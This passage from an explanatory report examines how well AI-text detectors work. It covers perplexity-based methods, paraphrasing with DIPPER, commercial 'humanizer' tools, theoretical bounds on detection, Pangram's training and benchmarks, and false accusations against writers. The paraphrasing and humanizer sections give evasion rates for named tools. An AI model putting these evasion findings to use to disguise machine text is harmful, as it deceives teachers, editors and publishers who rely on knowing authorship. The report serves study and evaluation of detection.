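The pattern was similar with a Qwen model and with machine-written opening sentences. Xu and colleagues then trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary web text. Both detectors again scored the models' continuations as much more human, which suggests that instruction tuning caused the pattern, rather than some other difference between the versions.

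*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. The study compared base and assistant continuations of the same human openings in five genres, kept the lengths similar and filtered out nonsensical or repetitive base-model text. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the assistant texts and 9.2% of the base texts, while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Fast-DetectGPT was the only detector that didn't flag assistant texts more often than base texts, but it also wrongly flagged many human texts.

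High perplexity can't be the whole explanation, since Pangram and GPTZero are trained classifiers. Most of their machine-written training examples probably came from assistants, so they learned to recognize an assistant's style. If so, they miss the same kind of text as the likelihood-based detectors, for a related reason.

Base-model text still differs measurably from human text, even if the leading commercial detectors mostly missed it in the tests of 2026. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) tested DivEye, a detector that uses the way unpredictability varies within a text, on eight versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B. Its accuracy was 97.33% for the base version and 100% for some of the versions with further training. The test used only 600 texts. If they were spread evenly over the eight versions, the difference between those two figures is two texts.

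Tuning is also not the only cause of low perplexity. With greedy decoding, Binoculars detected 99.9% of RAID's base-model texts, the same share as for the assistants. Base-model text evades detection most easily when the user also samples broadly, and most people instead use chatbots, which run on tuned models.

### How far quality limits the trick

In Dubois and colleagues' data, temperatures of 1.1 and above led to nonsense, grammatical errors and switches into other languages. The AUROCs near zero were therefore mostly measured on text that a teacher would reject without a detector.

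Milder settings, though, can weaken these detectors considerably without ruining the text, but they don't reverse the detectors' ranking of human and machine text. The same study also tested eta sampling, which drops tokens whose probability is below a threshold that depends on the model's uncertainty. At its loosest setting, the text had a perplexity of 17, close to the 14 of human writing, and about the same variety of words. On this text, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.77 and Fast-DetectGPT had one of 0.78.

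Repetition penalties are harder to judge. Dugan and colleagues say that sampling with a penalty often makes text sound more human. If so, their lowest detection rates would matter in practice. But Dubois and colleagues found that even a penalty of 1.05 raised word variety far above the human range, and that stronger penalties often produced nonsense. RAID used a penalty of 1.2, so some of the texts that Binoculars missed were probably poor. The effect may differ between models, though, and neither study had people rate the quality of these texts.

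Garcés Arias and colleagues compared detectability with human ratings for 300 texts and found almost no relationship. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and favours the most probable overall, was the easiest method to detect and averaged 2.0 out of 5. Contrastive search, which penalises candidates that resemble the text so far, included the hardest setting to detect, with an AUROC of only 0.53. Its average rating was 2.3, compared with 3.26 for human writing.

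## Paraphrasing, humanizer tools and the limits of detection

A high sampling temperature makes machine text less predictable, but it soon makes the text worse too. Paraphrasing the finished text with a second model can change its perplexity just as much and still leave it readable. The final word choices then follow the second model's patterns rather than the generating model's.

Suppose that at many points in a text, three wordings would express the same thing. The same model generates and scores the text, and it gives these wordings probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A paraphraser uses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

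| Text | Average loss | Perplexity | Actual loss divided by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As generated | 0.80 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| After paraphrasing | 1.57 | 4.8 | 1.95 |

Of the paraphrased text's average loss of 1.57, 0.54 comes from scoring it with the wrong model. A model that matched the paraphraser would have an average loss of only 1.03, so the text is not especially random. Dividing by the expected loss, as Binoculars does, doesn't help, because the expected loss is calculated for text the scoring model would have written. DetectGPT fails for a similar reason. It looks for text at a local peak of the model's probability, and paraphrasing has already moved the text off that peak.

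Paraphrasing can also leave the loss low, or even reduce it, if the paraphraser tends to choose the same words as the scoring model or writes more predictably than the first model did.

### DIPPER

Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, built DIPPER, a paraphrasing model with 11 billion parameters. They trained it on foreign novels that had been translated into English more than once. Translators word the same paragraph differently, which gave 6.3 million pairs of matching passages. Unlike most earlier paraphrasers, which worked sentence by sentence, DIPPER rewrites several sentences together, considers the surrounding text and can change the order of the sentences.

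The team had three language models continue Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens, then ran detectors on the continuations before and after paraphrasing. The table shows detection rates for GPT-2 XL and Meta's open model OPT-13B at a 1% false positive rate, with DIPPER at its strongest setting.

| Detector | GPT-2 XL, original | GPT-2 XL, paraphrased | OPT-13B, original | OPT-13B, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
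| DetectGPT | 70.3% | 4.6% | 14.3% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero (early 2023) | 13.9% | 1.2% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6% | 14.8% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
| Watermark | 100% | 57.2% | 99.9% | 52.8% |

Paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate from about 70% to about 5%, but 70% was its best case. Before paraphrasing, it caught only 14% of the OPT-13B texts and none of those by GPT-3.5, the largest model in the test, so it was already failing on the newer models.

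Krishna and colleagues checked in two ways whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. First, they used a model to score how similar each paraphrase was to its original. Unrelated paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09, and two human translations of the same paragraph averaged 0.76. At the strongest paraphrasing setting, 94% of the GPT-2 XL paraphrases and 88% of the GPT-3.5 ones scored above 0.76. Second, three English teachers or editors compared the meaning of 60 pairs of passages, and about 81% of their ratings were "nearly" or "approximately" equivalent.

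The human check is weaker than it looks. A rating of "nearly equivalent" allowed minor factual differences, and the share of good ratings fell to 70% for the passages with the most changed vocabulary. The setting behind the 4.6% figure reordered sentences, but none of the 60 paraphrases people rated had reordered sentences, so the only evidence that meaning survived at that setting comes from the similarity model.

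### Rewriting that helps the detector

These results are out of date, because OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 and GPTZero changed its method that autumn. Results from later tests vary more, partly because the second model is now often a chatbot with its own stylistic patterns.

In an early test of paraphrasing, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rewrote texts up to five times in a row for *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*. When a small Llama 2 model rewrote news text generated by a larger one, the detection rate of the best version of DetectGPT fell from 61% to 6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Detection by plain likelihood fell from 99% to 65% after one round and to 48% after five. The two Llama models probably produce similar text, which would have kept the rewritten text fairly predictable.

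*Detecting the Machine* (2026) had a small Qwen model rewrite ChatGPT's answers twice, lightly and then heavily. The light rewrite made the answers easier to detect, apparently because the small model added patterns of its own. The heavy rewrite cut the most vulnerable classifier's detection rate from 99.5% to 67.5%.

Creanga and Dinu found something similar with a classifier trained on the M4 collection. After a Mistral model rewrote machine text over three rounds to make it sound more human, the classifier still caught 95% of the samples. But at the same threshold it flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, so the 95% detection rate shows little ability to distinguish machine text from formal human writing. With a threshold strict enough to remove those false positives, it caught 1.2% of machine texts. Creanga and Dinu suggest that the rewrites stayed detectable because their verbs were more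 varied than a human writer's. Length may explain much of that variety, since the rewrites averaged only 18 verbs against 62 in the human texts, and verbs are less likely to repeat in a short text.

Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Humanized but Still True?* by keeping the content fixed. They had language models rewrite each of 92 passages by US federal agencies in a deliberately stereotyped chatbot style. An open "humanizer" model then rewrote the results to sound human. The table shows AUROCs against the human originals.

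| Detector | Chatbot-style rewrite | After the humanizer |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| RADAR (classifier trained against a paraphraser) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Jev (general model asked who wrote the text) | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The humanizer made the text harder for Jev and RADAR to recognise but easier for both likelihood-based detectors. Jev was by far the most accurate, though at its default threshold it misclassified 24% of the human originals as machine-written.

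On the 38 passages from 2026, rewritten by recent models from OpenAI and Google, the AUROCs of Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT fell to 0.37 and 0.39 before any humanizing. Both detectors tended to score the chatbot versions as more human than the human originals. Wang and colleagues don't know why, but they ruled out line breaks. The content can't explain it either, because both versions state the same facts. One possible cause is the style that the prompt demanded, with abstract nouns, hedges and sentences of 22 to 30 words, which may be less predictable to a scoring model from 2023 than ordinary agency prose.

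Detectors show a similar weakness on *ARB* (2026), a benchmark that separates text written entirely by a model from human text that a model reworded. Wang and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of the entirely model-written text but only 15% to 31% of the reworded text. Reworded human text keeps names, claims and an order of ideas that a model would not have come up with, so much of its unpredictability remains.

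### Commercial humanizers

Several companies sell "humanizers", tools that reword machine-written text and are meant to make it pass as human. Wang and colleagues audited 11 of them, using a public leaderboard's October 2026 outputs for 33 machine-written texts. Seven commercial detectors had scored every output. The average probability they assigned to a human author ranged from 0.13 for one humanizer to 0.96 for another, so whether detectors catch humanized text depends heavily on which tool produced it.

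The audit mainly checked whether facts survived the rewriting. Depending on the tool, at least one number, name or quotation was changed or dropped in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, which were often sample phrases rather than someone's speech. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. These percentages rest on about 20 texts per tool and an automatic checker that was sometimes wrong, but they are high enough to matter to anyone who publishes such text. Similarity scores like those used in the leaderboards and the DIPPER study can easily miss a changed date.

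Tools that were better at evading detectors tended to preserve less of the original, with a rank correlation of −0.46. With only 11 tools, zero is within the margin of error, so the audit doesn't establish a trade-off.

### The August 2026 study of academic abstracts

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame compared a humanizer's effect with that of ordinary AI editing. They collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made three more versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the full article, and a new abstract written from the article. The detectors Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero scored every version at a threshold of 0.5. The humanizer Undetectable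 AI then rewrote everything, and the detectors scored the texts again.

| Share of texts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |
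| The three Gemini versions, humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |

The humanizer removed nearly all of the signal Pangram could use to distinguish the Gemini versions from the originals. After both had gone through the tool, Pangram flagged 3.4% of the recent Gemini versions and 3.3% of the recent originals.

Flag rates on recent original abstracts varied widely by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of those in chemistry and 26.6% of those in theology, though some of the originals may have been written with AI. Both detectors gave higher scores to abstracts with a larger share of long words and of words from a standard academic vocabulary list. The humanizer reduced both shares, which may be part of how it works, but a correlation can't establish that.

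Before humanizing, the detectors agreed moderately. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 in the older set and 0.74 in the newer one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between verdicts beyond chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.50 and 0.54. After humanizing, the correlations fell to 0.10 and 0.19 and the kappas to 0.20 and 0.22. Some of that fall occurred because almost every score was near zero, which left little to rank. Even so, a second detector is much less useful for confirming the first on humanized text.

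The abstracts that Gemini rewrote without the article are the hardest to judge, and Karr and colleagues interpret their results in two ways. If text reworded by a model counts as machine-written, Pangram's 64.4% is a detection rate, and its error is the 35.6% it missed. If the text still belongs to the human who did the research, and the model only polished it, 64.4% is the share of legitimate authors whom the detector would put under suspicion. Because the interpretation of the same scores depends on how the text is labelled, Karr and colleagues warn against treating the flags on edited text and the misses on humanized text as two error rates of one test.

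They still draw the policy conclusion that honest editing carries a higher risk of punishment than evasion does. Their results support this for the editing they tested, but that editing was not very light, since the prompt asked Gemini to make the abstract "sound better and more human-like" and to make at least some changes. A student who only has a model correct their grammar may face a much lower risk, but the study didn't measure that. It also didn't check whether the humanized abstracts were still accurate.

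Its result for Undetectable AI doesn't carry over to every detector either. In the October audit, that tool had the worst average human probability of the 11, at 0.13. The audit used different kinds of text, more detectors and possibly a different version of the tool. Detector companies also retrain against humanizers, as Pangram does, so a measured evasion rate may not last long.

### The AUROC bound

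Some researchers argue that detection must eventually fail. Sadasivan and colleagues base this on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the two sources' probabilities of producing a text from any given set. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

Every detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the same probability for a human text. The detection rate can therefore exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and it can't exceed 1. Averaging this ceiling over all false positive rates gives the bound:

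AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, that is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. For a TV of 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column shows that even if human and machine text differ by a total variation distance of 0.5, no detector can catch much more than half of the machine texts at a false positive rate that a school might accept.

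The bound is a theorem that holds for any two sources, but the forecast that detection will get harder also assumes that better models have a lower TV from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, in which the larger models were closer to human text. To make the estimates feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Grouping can hide differences but can't create them, so in principle this measures a lower limit on the true TV, and a fall in that limit doesn't prove that the true TV fell. The estimates also cover only base models, and a more capable assistant may well be easier to detect because of its instruction tuning.

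The same mathematics helps explain the mixed results on paraphrasing. If one paraphraser rewrote both the human and the machine texts, the TV between them could only shrink or stay the same. In practice, a detector compares paraphrased machine text with untouched human text, and paraphrasing can increase or decrease that distance.

### The reply: more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues accept the bound, but argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection looks hopeless only if the detector gets a single short sample. With n independent samples from one source, the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections of n samples, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows as 1/TV², where TV is the single-sample distance. Halving that distance therefore quadruples the text needed, but doesn't make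 detection impossible.

Suppose people use some turn of phrase in 45% of their sentences and a machine uses it in 55%, with no other difference. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1. A detector that counts the phrase over 100 sentences has an AUROC of about 0.92 and catches about a third of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Over 400 sentences, it catches about 95% at the same false positive rate.

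Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two independent passages from the same source together. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of an OpenAI classifier by about 15%, but it still performed better on longer text.

The two results are compatible because their TVs refer to different amounts of text. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever text the detector receives. If that is a single 300-word essay with a small TV, no detector can do much better than chance from the essay alone. For a social media account with thousands of posts, the TV of the whole collection can be close to 1 even when each post's TV is small. The bound then allows an AUROC close to 1.

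The reply assumes that the samples are independent. Sentences in an essay share a subject and a style, so each adds less than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent sentences, and the required number of sentences rises as the dependence gets stronger and the groups of related sentences get larger.

A harder problem is that more text doesn't remove the differences between human authors. If a person happens to use the phrase in 55% of her sentences, a sample of 400 will contain it about as often as machine-written text would, and the detector will wrongly flag her about 95% of the time. The risk of a false accusation depends on how much the individual writer differs from the machine, and the detector usually has none of her earlier work for comparison.

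### When a paraphrased text is still machine-written

All of these rates depend on the label chosen for the paraphrased texts. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) compares this choice to the puzzle of a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. On one view, the author is whoever created the content, even if a model later rewords it. On another, whoever transforms a text becomes its author. The paper concludes that the right answer depends on the use.

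A practical first step is to record the origin of each text's content and wording separately, as *ARB* does. A chatbot's essay reworded by another model is machine-made in both, while a student's essay polished by a model has human content and machine wording. Someone who wants to keep machine prose out of training data will care about the wording and may want to remove both essays, but a teacher who wants to know whether the student did the thinking will care about the content and treat them differently. Likelihood scores measure only wording, and they do so unreliably after a rewrite.

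Two newer methods try to measure something closer to what the teacher wants. One of them, *IdeaLens* (2026), reduces a document to an outline of its ideas and has a model paraphrase the outline. The paraphrase shares under 1% of its five-word sequences with the document. Pangram rated almost all of the paraphrased outlines from human documents as AI, which is reasonable because a model had chosen the words. *IdeaLens* could still separate them from the outlines of machine-written documents.

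*MixDetect* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with an estimate of AI editing for each word. It multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity to get a total for the text. A light polish throughout an essay (say 0.8 × 0.25) and one fully machine-written passage in an otherwise untouched essay (0.2 × 1.0) both come to 0.2. A school might allow the first but punish a student for the second, so it would need the word-by-word estimates as well as the total.

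Small changes in meaning can add up when a text is paraphrased repeatedly. In Sadasivan and colleagues' study, human raters gave 70% of the paraphrases made with DIPPER one of the top two marks for preserving content, but only 35% the top mark. After five rounds of paraphrasing, even searching a provider's stored outputs for a similar text often failed. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, points out that such a failure could mean either that the search missed a text with the same meaning or that the meaning had changed.

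A student can also read a chatbot's essay and retell it in their own words. A detector that analyzes only the wording can't identify the machine's contribution, because the wording is entirely human. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation of the work, which could reveal this case as well as the others.

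## Pangram and detectors trained on examples

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and machine writing from labelled examples of both, without being programmed to look for predictable words. It scores each example from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and training adjusts its weights, the numbers it uses to compute the score, to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. Pangram, Originality.ai and the current GPTZero work this way.

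In principle, such a classifier learns the ratio that perplexity only half measures. Suppose it sees equal numbers of human and machine texts, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that a human and a machine write text x. Under the standard training objective, the best possible score for x is:

score = q(x) / (q(x) + p(x))

An ideal classifier gives a score of 0.5 to a text that a person and a machine are equally likely to write, and 0.999 to one that a machine is 1,000 times as likely to write, however unusual its words are. A real classifier only approximates these scores, because it has to generalise from a limited set of examples, and it is least accurate on kinds of text that are rare in that set.

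### Pangram's training method

Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe how their company built its detector. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. More than half were reviews and a quarter were books. The collection also included 165,000 texts by learners of English, but only 23,000 pieces of student writing.

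For the machine-written examples, Emi and Spero had language models write "mirrors" of human texts, on the same subject and of about the same length. To mirror a restaurant review, for example, the prompt gives the restaurant's name, the number of stars and the word count. Without mirrors, the classifier could learn to judge a text by its subject. If 20% of the machine essays but only 2% of the human ones were about technology, it would treat that subject as raising the odds of machine authorship tenfold. Emi and Spero also removed openings such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would have made the task too easy.

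Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping. Accuracy stayed below 98% even with a million examples, apparently because most texts were too easy to teach the classifier anything new. So Emi and Spero searched for difficult ones, a method called hard negative mining:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 examples.
2. Run it on the large pool of human texts and collect those it wrongly flags, up to 10,000 for each kind of writing.
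3. Generate a mirror of each wrongly flagged text, and add both to the training set.
4. Retrain, and repeat for as long as the classifier improves.

The table shows false positive rates on human texts that they had kept out of the search.

| Kind of writing | First classifier | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Learners of English | 1.44% | 0.01% |
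| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| All kinds, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

An invented example shows why this works on formulaic prose. Suppose the phrase "in accordance with" appears in 10 human texts and 90 machine texts in the first training set. The classifier learns to treat it as nine-to-one evidence of machine writing, and wrongly flags 400 human contracts that contain it. Their 400 mirrors are also contracts, and 380 of them use the phrase. Adding both groups to the training set brings the totals to 410 human and 470 machine texts with the phrase, so it is now hardly evidence. The classifier must then find another difference between human and machine contracts, if there is one.

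A fixed formula can't learn from its mistakes like this. If a perplexity detector misjudges 10,000 contracts, its developers can only move the threshold, which lets more machine text through in every other genre. Emi calls this the biggest shortcoming of such detectors. Corrections such as the Binoculars ratio help, but a person has to think of each one.

The same method can correct a detector's errors on non-native writing. Emi and Spero report no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays, which they had kept out of training, or on 3,907 essays by English learners in US schools. On 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates, they report about five false positives (0.09%).

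Those are the company's own tests, but outside researchers found something similar with GPTZero. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran it on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for people who had taken a language test. This is more convincing than another perfect score on the TOEFL essays, because the applications were real and varied.

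### The University of Chicago test

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), a study by two University of Chicago economists, tested three commercial detectors and one free one. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, covering news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, plus a matching set written by each of four language models. The table shows the error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as machine-written.

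| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 missed | Claude Opus 4 missed | Claude Sonnet 4 missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 classifier | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The free detector in the last row is also a trained classifier, but its examples of machine text came from GPT-2. It flagged nearly everything, so its low miss rates don't show that it can tell machine text from human text. Training on examples evidently isn't enough if the examples are old.

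Jabarian and Imas conclude that Pangram is clearly the best detector. At this threshold, it flagged no human text, but GPTZero missed fewer texts from three of the four models. Pangram may have avoided false positives partly because it trained on similar human texts, or even some of the same ones. The human passages included Amazon and Yelp reviews and novels from Project Gutenberg, and Emi and Spero used the same sources for their own benchmark.

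Shorter texts were harder to classify. For the comparison by length, Jabarian and Imas tuned the thresholds to the texts they were testing, so these results are better than an ordinary user would get. The ranges cover different genres and, for missed machine-written texts, different generating models.

| Length | Pangram, human flagged | GPTZero, human flagged | Pangram, machine missed | GPTZero, machine missed |
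|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels and résumés (800–1,000 words) | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0% | 0–3.2% |
| News and blogs (200–460 words) | 0–0.1% | 0.5–1.0% | 0–1.0% | 0–4.5% |
| Reviews (80–130 words) | 0.5–0.8% | 1.0–2.4% | 0–2.0% | 0.5–7.0% |
| Passages under 50 words | 0–2.5% | 0–3.3% | 0–22% | 0–44% |

The alarming figures in the last row come from very short news items by Claude Opus 4. There were apparently only nine, of which Pangram missed two and GPTZero missed four.

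Jabarian and Imas also put every machine text through a humanizer, StealthGPT. Pangram still missed at most 5% in any combination of genre and model, while Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. In one sample output, StealthGPT also introduced an error by crediting advice on respectful language to a "Council of Mayo Clinic", which the original machine text doesn't mention.

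They propose that an institution choose a detector by first setting a policy cap, which is the highest false positive rate the institution will accept. It then sets each detector's threshold to stay within the cap and compares how much machine text each one misses. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of each model's texts, Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them.

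That last result is weak evidence of how well GPTZero recognises machine text. About 14 of the 1,992 human passages scored as high as most machine texts, so no threshold could exclude those 14 and still flag anything. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero missed only 0.2% to 2.9% of machine texts. Fourteen errors in 1,992 are also compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 1.2%, so the test can't establish that GPTZero exceeds the 0.5% cap. A cap is a sensible way to choose a detector, but testing one this strict requires a much larger sample of human texts.

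### New generating models

The main weakness of a trained classifier is that it depends on its training data. Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human for several weeks. By the company's own measure, version 3.3 was more than four times better than its predecessor at detecting text from Claude Opus 4.7.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* shows the size of this problem most clearly. The researchers had 23 versions of language models reduce 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT to key points, then write new abstracts from those points. They trained their own classifiers and set them to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on the version they were judging caught almost all of its abstracts. Classifiers trained only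 on the same company's earlier versions caught at least 85% in 18 of 20 cases. The two exceptions were GPT-5, where they caught 27%, and Muse-Glimmer, a 2026 open model from Meta, where they caught 4%.

These failures were correlated with changes in vocabulary. The more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A detector can therefore work well through several releases and then fail suddenly.

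Retraining on all 23 versions didn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each version and counted an abstract as machine-written if any classifier flagged it, they caught nearly all the machine text but wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single classifier trained on all the versions wrongly flagged under 1% of the human abstracts but missed a third of the abstracts Muse-Glimmer wrote.

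The same trade-off was more extreme for Pangram 3.3.2, which flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but labelled many rewrites fully human, from 6.5% of those by GPT-5 to 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. The ideas in the rewrites came from humans, which probably makes them harder to detect than text a model writes from scratch.

Detectors also work less well when a model imitates an author's style. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 500-word passages. The human passages came from 99 established authors. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the machine passages, given either a short prompt or five pieces by one of the authors with instructions to copy that author's style.

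| Detector | Human text flagged | Short prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Scientific imitation, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

Anyone with a chatbot and a few writing samples can do this without a paraphrasing tool. Epoch counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6%.

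Pangram has since replaced version 3 with version 4. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. Outside tests support the false positive rate better than the miss rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. But on a benchmark of machine text in languages other than English, it caught only 71%.

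*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts and caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Emi of Pangram co-wrote the paper, so the test isn't entirely independent.

Pangram has also claimed progress against humanizers, with 98.83% detection across 13 tools, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This claim needs independent testing because version 3.2 had missed nearly everything that Undetectable AI rewrote in the August study of academic abstracts.

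### Unfamiliar and formulaic genres

Emi and Spero trained their classifier without any email, then tested it on messages from executives at Enron, the collapsed energy company. The first version wrongly flagged 6.6% of the messages as machine-written. After the search for difficult examples in other genres, the rate was 0.8% according to the report's text and 0.00% according to its table. The lower figure may belong to a version that had trained on email. Even 0.8% is a large improvement, but it is 40 times the average for genres the classifier had trained on.

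Predictable forms of writing still cause more errors than ordinary prose. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report false positive rates of 0.02% for English academic writing and 0.49% for poetry, and warn that lists, instructions, technical manuals and templated writing are more prone to false positives. Pangram excludes AI translations and reference sections from the scope of version 4.1, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes. The weakness is much smaller than it was with perplexity, but a verdict on a form letter is still likely to be less reliable.

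### Writers and unexplained verdicts

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a prospective client a sample she had written herself and heard back that several detectors had flagged it. It also reports that Janelle Shane, a science blogger, tested excerpts from her own 2019 book in late 2022, and one detector labeled a passage machine-written with 98.7% confidence.

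Neither case is good evidence about the best current detectors. Shane's test predates them, and a published book may have been in a scoring model's training data. NPR doesn't name the tools that flagged McGraw. She believes she lost the job because of the flags, but the client said its reasons were experience and fit. Either way, because of the accusation, she now avoids certain words, no longer uses em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas.

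She couldn't get a reason, because a neural classifier's score, unlike a likelihood score, doesn't break down word by word. It comes from a very large number of weights that have no individual meaning. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has called his detector essentially a black box, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, wants publishers to disclose their methods and let authors defend themselves. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that editors should reject a submission they suspect but not accuse its author.

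General-purpose chatbots can now give reasons for their verdicts. Desai and colleagues asked several of them who had written a text, and the best matched Pangram's accuracy and quoted passages as the supposed basis for the verdict. The magazine *Granta* had tried this in May 2026 on a story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, after an accusation that AI had written it, and critics mocked the magazine for asking Claude. The organisers cleared the author, and the story won the prize.

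But a chatbot's explanation doesn't record how it reached its verdict. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a text to be human, it sometimes cited a date in the text as evidence that the text was older than language models. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, and no more than four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, so the dates had apparently had little effect on those verdicts. An accused writer could dispute such an explanation, which isn't possible with a bare score, but refuting it wouldn't prove the verdict wrong.

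There is much weaker support for the claim in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) that Pangram flagged 44% of Melville's novel as machine-written. The whole book couldn't be submitted at once, so Brinsa scanned it in blocks and added up the results, and the total depends on where the blocks began and ended. Nobody has independently confirmed the result. It is also hard to reconcile with the Chicago test, in which an earlier version of Pangram flagged none of 1,000 excerpts from old novels at a threshold of 0.5. The book's format or the version of the detector may explain the difference, but the 44% figure remains anecdotal until someone repeats the scan and publishes the blocks.

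### How many flags are correct

A teacher can't work out how likely it is that a flagged essay is machine-written from the detector's error rate alone, even if that rate is well measured. The teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of all the essays that machines wrote. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% checks 1,000 essays.

If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, the detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are machine-written, the same detector catches 16 and wrongly flags about 10 of the 980 human ones, so only about 62% of its flags are correct.

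In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f:

share of flags that are correct = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

The table keeps the detection rate at 80% and varies the other two.

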